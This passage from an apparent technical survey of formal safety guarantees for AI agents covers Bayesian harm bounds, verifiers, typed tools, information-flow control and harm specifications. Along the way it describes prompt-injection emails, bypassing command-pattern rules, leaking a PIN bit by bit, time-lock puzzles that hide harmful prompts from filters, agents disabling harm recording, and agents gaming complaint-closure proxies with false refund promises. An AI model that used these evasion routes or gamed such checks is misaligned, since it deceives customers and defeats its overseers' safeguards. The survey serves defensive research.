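An agent's observations are not independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For this case, the researchers rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time and for every action:

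$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the true theory. The safeguard rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose there are three theories that started out equally likely, and an agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Probability after the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
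| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 2% |
| C | 0.02 | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is about 1.5%. For 90% confidence in the bound, $\alpha$ has to be just under 0.033, which excludes theory C and gives a bound of 2%. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.017, which keeps theory C and raises the bound to 60%. With a threshold of 5%, the safeguard would allow the action at 90% confidence and reject it at 95%.

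The probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues need the true model, whereas this bound only needs the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the candidates that are statistically closest to it, which can still be wrong about a rare disaster. Long lists of candidates create another problem, because they spread the prior probability over more theories. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, 90% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below one in ten million, which is so low that almost every theory that predicts harm can still block an action.

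Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their bandit had ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features contributed to the reward. This gave 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the options with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, with at most 25 steps per episode.

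The theorem's guarantee kept the agent safe in practice only with a small $\alpha$, when the safeguard rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, the safeguard rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a simpler safeguard that used the average prediction of all the theories.

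Another safeguard in the experiment was given the true theory. With a threshold of 10% per action, it still let the agent die often, because risks judged one action at a time add up, as they do with the basic probabilistic shields. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

A cautious safeguard has an advantage when the agent might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. They make the same predictions while the recording works, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. A safeguard that relied only on the theory about records would treat disabling the recording as harmless. With a small enough $\alpha$, the set of plausible theories very probably keeps both until the recording first fails. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the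 cautious safeguard can block the first attempt.

Several obstacles remain before such a safeguard could supervise a general-purpose agent. A complete theory of the world is too large to compute with, so Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They also have no limit on how overcautious the safeguard could be, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One remedy they consider is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Finally, computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so a neural network would have to estimate it. The theorem does not cover the network's errors, and the researchers leave open how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit those errors.

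## Actions made of text and code

Even with a perfect world model, a shield is useless if it cannot identify the agent's next action. The car at the wall has three actions and Reed and Lahijanian's satellite has 35, so a computer can calculate the result of each one in advance. Other controllers choose a number, such as a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees. Designers can divide that range into cells, as they do with positions and speeds, because turning the wheel by 10.1 degrees has almost the same effect as turning it by 10.

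An agent built on a language model acts by choosing text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it can write about $10^{470}$ different 100-word messages. Grouping these messages into cells doesn't help much, because similar texts can have very different effects. On a Linux computer, `rm -r tmp/*` empties the folder "tmp", while `rm -r tmp/ *`, with one extra space, also deletes nearly everything else in the current folder.

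| Agent | What it chooses at each step | How a checker can find out what the choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving at a wall | One of three speed changes | Look it up |
| Satellite | One of 35 actions | Look it up in an abstraction computed beforehand |
| Agent with a fixed set of tools | A function from a list, with arguments that may include free text | Compare the arguments with the rules for that function |
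| Agent with a command line | Any program | Analyse the program and everything it calls |
| Agent with a web browser | A click or some typed text | Find out how the website will respond |

A list of forbidden texts is easy to get around because nobody can list them all. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, discuss coding agents whose permission rules compare each command with a list of patterns. A rule may block the usual command for reading a certain file, but the agent can still open the file with a program in the programming language Python, and there are endless ways to write that program. Such rules can also fail on ordinary commands. In March 2026, a bug in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let forbidden commands through because the agent checked only the first of several commands joined by "&&".

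The effect of a text also depends on who or what interprets it. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives the example of an email saying that, for legal reasons, the reader must send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without asking anyone. An employee might find this suspicious, but an AI agent asked only to summarise the mailbox may obey. The email is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that the agent was meant only to read. A shield that checks outgoing emails would therefore need to know whether a person or another agent will read them.

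Harm can also build up over many actions that are each harmless. Suppose an agent must not reveal a customer's four-digit PIN, but an outsider can see whether the safeguard blocked a request. If the outsider gets the agent to make a request that is blocked only when the PIN is above 5,000, the result halves the number of possible PINs. Fourteen such attempts reveal the whole PIN. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in CaMeL, an existing defence against prompt injection. CaMeL reruns a program after a failure without tracking what the failure revealed, so an attacker can extract a secret one bit at a time.

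### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a checker that would overcome the problem of endless variation by predicting the behaviour of any program.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete the payroll file. Take any program P and write a new program that first runs P, without access to the file, and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

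The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle examine them all, but state explosion makes this infeasible for all but tiny programs.

A gatekeeper can still block every unsafe program by rejecting whatever its checker cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem implies only that it must also reject some safe programs. How many depends on the programs and on the checker.

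Linux has used a gatekeeper of this kind for years. Users can load small programs, written in a format called eBPF, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash or compromise the whole machine. Before the kernel runs such a program, a verifier must establish that it finishes and touches only the memory it is allowed to use. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a safe program that fails this test. It writes up to 800 bytes into a buffer of 800 bytes, then fills at most the remaining space. If the first step writes $u$ bytes, the second ends no later than byte

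$$u + (800 - u) = 800.$$

The verifier keeps only a range for each number. It records that $u$ and $800-u$ are each between 0 and 800, but not that one falls when the other rises. It therefore calculates that the second step could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The grids behind shields rule out some safe states in a similar way, by including combinations that never occur.

This caution creates extra work for programmers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of well-known eBPF projects made to get programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. In 27 cases, the developers had to break up a large program because it exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of another project split their program into seven.

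An AI agent can rewrite a rejected program more easily than a human can, so false rejections may matter less for an agent. But the Linux verifier checks only properties of the computer's memory and running time, so it can approve a program without any check on the program's purpose.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many companies guard language models with filters, usually smaller models that read a prompt or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot always work. Its main theorem covers filters that read prompts, run much faster than the model they protect, and accept nearly all innocent prompts, of which there must be a great many. Under a cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that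 no such filter can tell from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that reading it takes a fixed amount of computation. The key is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra computers do not speed this up. With $n=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings give 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, which allows them to replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by $6 \times 10 = 60$. That remainder is 4, and $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large $t$.

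The attacker encrypts a harmful request with this key and hides the result in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes prompts normally picks at random among the many plausible ways to continue a sentence, but the attacker lets the encrypted request determine these choices. The choices still look random to the filter, which isn't allowed to run long enough to solve the puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it, recover the request and carry it out.

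The model in the proof was designed to look for such puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, so the theorem does not show that filters for existing models must fail. But they point out that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a filter can fail even when it has more computing power than the model.

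Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, which is closer to what a gatekeeper for actions does. For every language model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The definition, constructed for the proof, counts an answer as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. That definition would be less artificial if the answer went to another AI agent that could decode it.

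Neither theorem rules out a gatekeeper that requires a proof, because both assume that the filter lets harmless text through. A gatekeeper that rejects everything unproven can reject both the disguised text and the harmless text. It also has more information than a filter, because it receives a proof along with the text. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use an untrusted AI if the AI that guards it must be just as capable. Dalrymple would answer that the gatekeeper can be much simpler than the AI, because the AI has to find the proof.

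For free text, though, the result means that a model like the one in the proof can get harmful messages past a fast gatekeeper that judges messages by their text alone and accepts most innocent ones. The theorem does not apply when an agent can only press one of five buttons, because five options are too few to hide a puzzle in. Restricting what the agent can express therefore makes its actions easier to check.

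### Typed tool calls

A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Each argument has a type, so the amount must be a number. A designer can add constraints, such as limiting the amount to £100 and the recipient to an approved list. The model still generates text, but the software around it discards anything that isn't a permitted call.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove that this software enforces its rules whatever the model writes. The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action of the declared type, and the Dafny verifier checks that no possible sequence of actions leads to a forbidden effect. The opponent here controls the AI, rather than the environment as in the safety game. The proof therefore still holds if a more capable model replaces the current one.

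The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface that offers four kinds of action. The agent may read files only inside its working folder and call only listed tools, and it must stop after a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each part.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the approved tools, and it depends on how narrow those tools are. If one of them runs arbitrary shell commands, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool. An approved email tool has the same problem, because the software can restrict the recipients but the body can contain any text. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method for this reason.

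They also found that a proof can succeed without protecting anything. In one test, the template for the safety rules did not match the agent's task, and the language model that wrote the specification left the relevant record empty. A rule such as "every recorded access is permitted" is true if nothing is recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three extra checks designed to catch bad specifications.

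An agent limited to a fixed set of tools cannot combine operations freely. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles bibliographies and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The safe design gives the agent a single tool that both fetches an entry and writes it to the file, so the agent cannot invent one. But if a user wants the earliest paper on a topic, the agent has to read through the results one by one, whereas a short program could sort them.

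### Programs that come with a proof

If an agent needs to write programs, a gatekeeper can require a proof with each one. Meijer proposes that the agent write its whole plan before it reads any data, and that a verifier check the plan before anything runs. For example, if the plan would send the contents of a mailbox to an outside address, the verifier can find that path and reject the plan, even if each step is harmless alone.

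The proof must cover what the plan leaves unchanged as well as what it achieves. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent's plan deletes every file ending in ".txt". This plan meets a specification that requires only that the two files be gone, so the specification must also require that all other files stay unchanged. Meijer did not measure how well agents work under these rules.

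Linux developers have used the same idea to make the kernel's verifier less strict. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed that when the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, it should formulate the question and leave the reasoning to a program outside the kernel. Let $P$ be what the verifier knows about the path through the program and $C$ the safety condition. The outside program has to prove that

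$$P \wedge \neg C$$

is impossible. In the example with the buffer, this means proving that no $u$ between 0 and 800 makes $u + (800-u)$ greater than 800. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and the kernel only has to check it. According to Cai and colleagues, this system and a related one have made it possible to accept thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

The checker must be correct because the kernel relies on it alone to decide whether a proof is valid. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker that Sun's system used. The checker accepted some steps without checking them, and the researchers forged a proof for an unsafe program. It had about 5,000 lines of code, compared with the few hundred that Dalrymple and colleagues estimated for theirs. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that it accepts only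 valid proofs and that its running time grows no faster than the size of its input. Keel is also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Its users still have to trust the part of the kernel that specifies what must be proved.

Writing the proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model developed a large proof about a compiler over about 96 hours, with human guidance. A few months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that a coding agent had proved, without human help, all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs.

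Even an ideal prover would leave some safe programs without a proof. If every safe program had one, a checker could run a program and search for a safety proof at the same time. Eventually either the program would do something unsafe or the search would succeed, so the checker would always reach an answer, which Rice's theorem rules out. In practice, people rarely need safe programs that lack a proof. A more common obstacle is that the program calls other software, such as a website's server, that nobody has reliably described.

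Zhou and colleagues avoid separate proofs by using the type system of the programming language Haskell. In Haskell, a program's type shows whether it can affect anything outside itself. If the developer asks the agent for a program of type "integer", the agent can write any calculation that produces one, but a program that also deletes files has a different type, so the system rejects it before running it. For the bibliography, the developer defines a type for DBLP entries that only the database function can produce. The agent can then sort and filter entries with its own code but cannot write an invented one to the file. It can also read some results and write another program in response, which has to obey the same rules or stricter ones. The approach gives up access to ordinary software that lacks such types.

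### Rules about where data may flow

Some useful rules can be enforced without predicting what a program will do. Information-flow control attaches labels such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data, and every value computed from labelled data inherits the labels. A function that sends money can then reject untrusted arguments, and a function that posts on a public website can reject secret ones. The designer has to label each source of data and add a check to each sensitive function, but doesn't have to anticipate every harmful combination of tools, because the labels follow the data from one tool to the next.

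Labels are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent must not reveal whether a customer's balance is above a limit. A program starts with two variables, A and B, both set to "true". If the balance is above the limit, the program sets A to "false". If A is still "true", it sets B to "false". B therefore stays "true" only if the balance is above the limit. In that case the program never changes B, so a system that labels only the variables the program changes leaves B marked as public. Garby and colleagues found this mistake in CaMeL.

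The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents, designed to exclude such mistakes. Its programs can prompt a language model, start a separate conversation, erase a conversation and run code the model has written. Every value and every conversation carries a label that records whether it is secret or untrusted. The program stops if a step would let secret or untrusted data influence something that is not labelled as such.

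The guarantee is a form of noninterference. In the simplest case, it means that changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. Language models are random, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead, and they have to allow for programs that stop without a result. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of each public output for two different secrets. The theorem requires that there be a single set of probabilities $\omega$, adding up to at most 1, with

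$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{for every output } q.$$

Suppose a program answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.3 for one secret, and 0.5 and 0.4 for another. In both cases it gives no answer with probability 0.1. The larger probability for "yes" is 0.6 and the larger for "no" is 0.4. These add up to 1, so the program passes. A program with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one secret and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other would fail, because the larger values add up to 1.8. A program that always finishes passes only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

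Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that every program in the calculus has this property, including any code that a language model writes while the program runs. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it does not apply to properties that all programs share. The calculus enforces the property by stopping programs, and it sometimes stops one whose untrusted data would have done no harm. The proof uses no world model and no assumption about how the language model behaves, and it also covers the software that calls the language model. An outsider may still learn a little from whether a program finished, so someone who can start the program repeatedly from outside could learn a PIN in the way described earlier.

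An agent written in the calculus resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The runs paired each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks, three times with each of three language models. In about two thirds of the pairs, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have used, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data was usually enough to stop it.

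With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the new agent completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its data-flow checks off and 18 with them on. The new agent did better than CaMeL with checks partly because it could endorse data by relabelling it as trusted. For instance, an agent that sorts emails into eight categories could endorse the category. The sender of an email could then influence which category the agent picks, but could not insert an instruction. With the two other models, the new agent completed 36 and 31 runs with endorsement, and 30 and 26 without it.

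Both successful attacks involved endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Without endorsement, the agent could not have made either the attacker's payment or the genuine one. The labels record where the payment details came from but cannot be used to check whether they are correct.

Zhou and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. Four recent models resisted all 105 attacks even without data-flow rules, so they simulated the worst case by making parts of the agent obey the injected instructions. Depending on the model, 16–42% of the attacks then succeeded without the rules, and none succeeded with them. But the rules also blocked legitimate work, which reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

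These results concern attackers who plant instructions in data, and they apply less to an AI that pursues harmful aims of its own. In the calculus, anything the planning model writes before it sees untrusted data counts as trusted. If the model chose the account number for a payment itself, the labels would not block the payment, and the payment tool would need a separate rule about recipients. The calculus would still prevent the model from sending secrets to public places if the designer had labelled the secrets and put checks on every outgoing channel.

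### Whether such an agent is still general-purpose

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they relied on the language models of the time. They recommended designs that prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. In the strictest design, a customer service agent only picks from a list of prepared actions, such as linking to the customer's last order, and never sees the results. In a looser one, the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading any data. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, an instruction hidden in the calendar cannot add another recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

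The later systems show that this trade-off was too pessimistic about what an agent can compute. An agent can write any calculation in Haskell or the LLMbda calculus and still come with a guarantee. Checking its actions limits only what it can do to the world, because someone has to describe each kind of effect beforehand and decide which uses are acceptable. A company can do this for its payment system and its files, and add more tools over time. Proponents could fairly say that an agent with several hundred such tools would be general enough for most office work, and ARIA never promised more from its programme than separate agents for separate applications.

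The number of tools is a poor measure of generality. An agent needs only two to use a web browser, one for clicking and one for typing, and with them it can buy a house or delete a customer database. The tools' types don't distinguish between these actions. To check what the agent does, a designer has to replace "click" with functions such as "buy" and "delete", which work only on websites that someone has already studied. The agent then cannot use unfamiliar websites, and doing so is much of what people want a general-purpose agent for.

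Conversation is even harder to divide up in this way. An agent that answers complaints has to write to customers in its own words, though a designer can restrict whom it writes to and which data it may mention. These restrictions can't always separate a genuine promise of a refund from a false one, because both can go to the same customer, use the same data and have the same type.

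## How much of what matters a specification can cover

A shield can block a false promise of a refund only if its specification forbids false promises in terms the shield can check. Specification coverage is the share of the harms people care about that the formal specification rules out. Nobody can calculate it exactly because nobody has a complete list of those harms.

Coverage also depends on what the agent can do. An airline's booking agent needs no rule against ordering dangerous chemicals until somebody gives it a web browser and a payment card. Its existing rules then cover a smaller share of the harms it could cause. An incomplete specification can therefore still be safe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

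### How harms get past the rules

Suppose the booking agent answers customers, changes their flights and pays refunds, while a shield checks each tool call against the airline's rules. A storm cancels a flight, and the agent moves a ten-year-old who is travelling alone to a connection with an overnight wait at a foreign airport. The shield allows the change because the rules cover fares, refunds and identity checks, but not children.

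An existing rule can also be formalised wrongly. The airline gives no refund once a customer has flown any part of a booking, but a programmer writes a check that refuses the refund only if the customer has flown every part. A customer who has flown out but not back can then reclaim the full fare. The check runs without errors and gives the right answer for every booking with a single flight.

Even a correct check may test only a proxy, something easy to measure that usually accompanies what people want. The airline wants its agent to solve customers' problems. Software can't measure that, so the shield lets the agent close a complaint only after the customer replies that the problem is solved. This rule works well with honest clerks, but an agent rewarded for each closed complaint may learn to get the reply sooner by promising a refund that will never arrive. The shield detects no violation,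 because the customer did reply.

Dalrymple and colleagues relate such cases to Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for an AI that is good at planning. They also require that an AI be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. This helps when the agent is trying to maximise the measure. In the complaint example, however, the agent is trying to maximise its reward, and the shield only blocks the other ways of earning it.

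Testing the rules on past cases would probably expose the refund error, since the result for a half-used booking is plainly wrong. It would not expose the problem with the complaints, because the rule worked while clerks applied it. It would reveal the risk to the child only if a similar case had already occurred.

Specifications will always leave some gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them with contracts, which could provide for everything only if the parties shared all information and could analyse every problem, and draft and enforce every clause, at no cost. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours, so people must accept less than a complete guarantee. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses information theory to argue that no specification of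 harm can be complete if harm is defined outside the system's specifications.

These arguments rule out a complete specification, but a shield can be useful without one. A short rule can also forbid infinitely many behaviours, as "the car never hits the wall" does. A long list is needed only where no short rule separates the harmful from the harmless, as with many of the things an agent might write to a customer.

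Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar case for AI, arguing that the problem is keeping a specification fixed, not writing one in the first place. An airline can correct its refund rule after a few mistaken payments, but a correction comes too late when the harm can't be undone.

### Eight levels of specification

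Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent has no rules |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | A panel reads a sample of conversations |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A second language model looks for "unfair treatment" |
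| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | No refund after the first flight |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | No false promises, where a neural network decides what counts as one |
| 5 | Formal rules built from parts that AI writes and humans audit | AI drafts a rule for each hazard, and staff check them all |
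| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | No customer comes to harm, with a formal definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context | The same specification would serve any agent |

The shields for the water tank and the car are at level 3. A classical shield offers one of the strongest kinds of proof, but it proves only a modest property. The safety game doesn't limit shields to level 3, because the algorithm accepts any set of bad states. But someone has to specify which states are bad, and the model has to contain the variables that make them bad.

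Shields are designed on the assumption that their rules can be checked without error. Level 4, which may look like the natural next step for agents that write text, can break that assumption. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows this with an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules: payments to any one recipient must stay below a daily cap, the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and it must not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can check the cap with a running total and the revocation with a single stored fact. But only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can decide whether a text contains personal data.

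With a fallible judge, the designer has to trade missed violations against blocked harmless emails. Ray proves that there is a best possible trade-off for any given information available to the judge, as long as blocking does not change what the agent proposes next. Combining several judges that use the same information cannot improve on that trade-off. Calibrating the judge on known violations can bound the average share it will miss if future violations resemble the known ones. Sometimes the only way to meet the bound is to block every email. An attacker who rewords messages to fool the judge also undermines the assumption that future violations will resemble known ones.

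### What the rules for existing agents cover

How far level 3 can go depends on the rules that real agents need. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University systematically searched for benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that evaluate the safety or security of language-model agents with tools. They found 80 from January 2022 to March 2026. For each one, they asked whether its rules were precise enough to prove, from a record of the agent's actions, that the agent had obeyed them.

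Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) include no rules. One of these tests whether agents refuse to forge a passport, but its instructions never tell them to put safety before obedience. Another 19 (24%) include only high-level goals, such as not fulfilling "anything unsafe", without explaining what is unsafe. Seven have verifiable rules, and the remaining five are unclear.

In five of those seven, the rules apply to everything the agent does. All five are for domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules, though one has verifiable rules for individual tasks, such as asking permission before clicking a particular button on a particular website.

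Next, the researchers asked which rules ordinary code can enforce without relying on a language model's judgement. They call such code a symbolic guardrail. They took the rules from two of the benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. To cover more fields, they tried to reconstruct the unwritten rules of other benchmarks, but the test cases contradicted each other. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, yet it is also supposed to answer an almost identical question.

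The researchers had language models write the rules for their third field, medical records. One model wrote 50 from a description of the assistant and its tools. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the assistant could cause harm.

Removing statements that were not rules for the agent left 126 rules across the three fields. Code can enforce 93 of these (74%). Of the 93, 88 (95%) need only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it, or asking the user to confirm. The other five need constraints on the order of actions or, as in the LLMbda calculus, on the flow of data.

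Finally, the researchers ran agents on the three benchmarks with all the rules in their instructions, once with the guardrails and once without. These are the results for GPT-5, a model from 2025:

| Agent | Rules that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
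| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, the agents broke none of the enforced rules, because the code rejects any tool call that would break one. They also completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails, although the small gain for the airline could be chance. Without guardrails, the older GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of the airline tasks, so better models do make fewer mistakes. But GPT-5 still broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant.

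### The rules that code could not enforce

The researchers sorted the other 33 rules into four groups. Some govern how the agent speaks. A medical assistant, for example, must remain neutral and offer no medical judgement. Others forbid the agent to make things up, so the airline's agent may give only information from the user or its tools. Code can check a ticket number against a database, but not whether a free-text sentence is supported. Such rules matter. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

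A third group requires the agent to follow a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The last group depends on common sense. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

Designers can make some of these rules enforceable by changing them. They can split a booking between two agents, so that the second starts only when the first has the customer's details. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking payment until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to check, but it is a proxy. A customer who writes "who will pay for my hotel?" gets no compensation, and an agent whose goal is customer satisfaction can tell customers which word to type.

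All four groups concern what the agent says or how it interprets what others say, while the enforceable rules mostly concern tool calls. For tool calls, a company can guarantee a lot without any world model, let alone the large ones that earlier proposals call for. For example, software can stop the agent from cancelling a stranger's ticket by comparing two names, without predicting how anyone will react.

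However, the 74% is a share of the rules that somebody stated, not of the harms that could occur, so it doesn't measure specification coverage. The medical assistant has only eight tools, but its hazard analysis produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many overlapped, and the researchers drew a random 4% for further work. Even when code can enforce a rule, someone has to know what the rule should say. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules required expert knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

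The evidence also does not cover general-purpose agents. This does not show that nobody can write rules for them, because benchmarks reflect what interests researchers. 20 of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents also lack agent-wide verifiable rules, even though such rules are feasible there. But the airline's rules are possible because its designers can list everything the agent can do. Hong and colleagues consider comprehensive rules "far more difficult" for agents with open-ended tasks and broad tools, and recommend domain-specific agents wherever a company needs guarantees.

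### Outcomes and the meaning of harm

A designer can cover more harms with fewer rules by specifying outcomes instead of actions. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety at the level of the whole system. It is easy to state that a self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian, but nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every pedestrian correctly in a camera image. That one rule covers every mistake by the camera software that could lead to such a collision.

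A specification can cover a harm that is a physical event a model can represent. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on the listener's circumstances and next actions, so a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but it is also difficult for a verifier to read a black-box model's beliefs reliably.

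A general rule against harm also needs a definition of harm. The most widely accepted definition compares how well off people are with how well off they would otherwise have been. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action or policy as the baseline for this comparison, while ARIA's example specification uses an AI that does nothing.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a case where the simple comparison fails. A military drone mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it. The rebels were about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all. The bombing does no harm under the simple comparison because the refugees would have died anyway, and ARIA's formula would not count their deaths.

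Their own definition assigns each outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, and adds a default utility $d$, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome $o$ with

$$u(o) < d \quad\text{and}\quad u(o) < u(o'),$$

where choosing this action over some alternative caused $o$ rather than $o'$. To judge what caused what, one may hold other facts as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees, who were already dead. If that fact stays fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them.

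The verdict still depends on choices that the mathematics does not determine. In another of their examples, an automated car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, but it is designed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. It therefore steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. A stricter version of the definition also requires that the alternative would not have been worse, and under that version the car did not harm him. But Bob insists that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car harmed him under the stricter version too.

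The default is equally open to dispute. Not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect a tip, but not in countries where they can't. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows where people disagree. But a shield needs a default before the agent acts, whereas a court can hear both sides after an accident. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect little trouble in practice because the relevant models should be small, which is more plausible for one road accident than for everything an office assistant might do.

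### Cautious rules and better drafting

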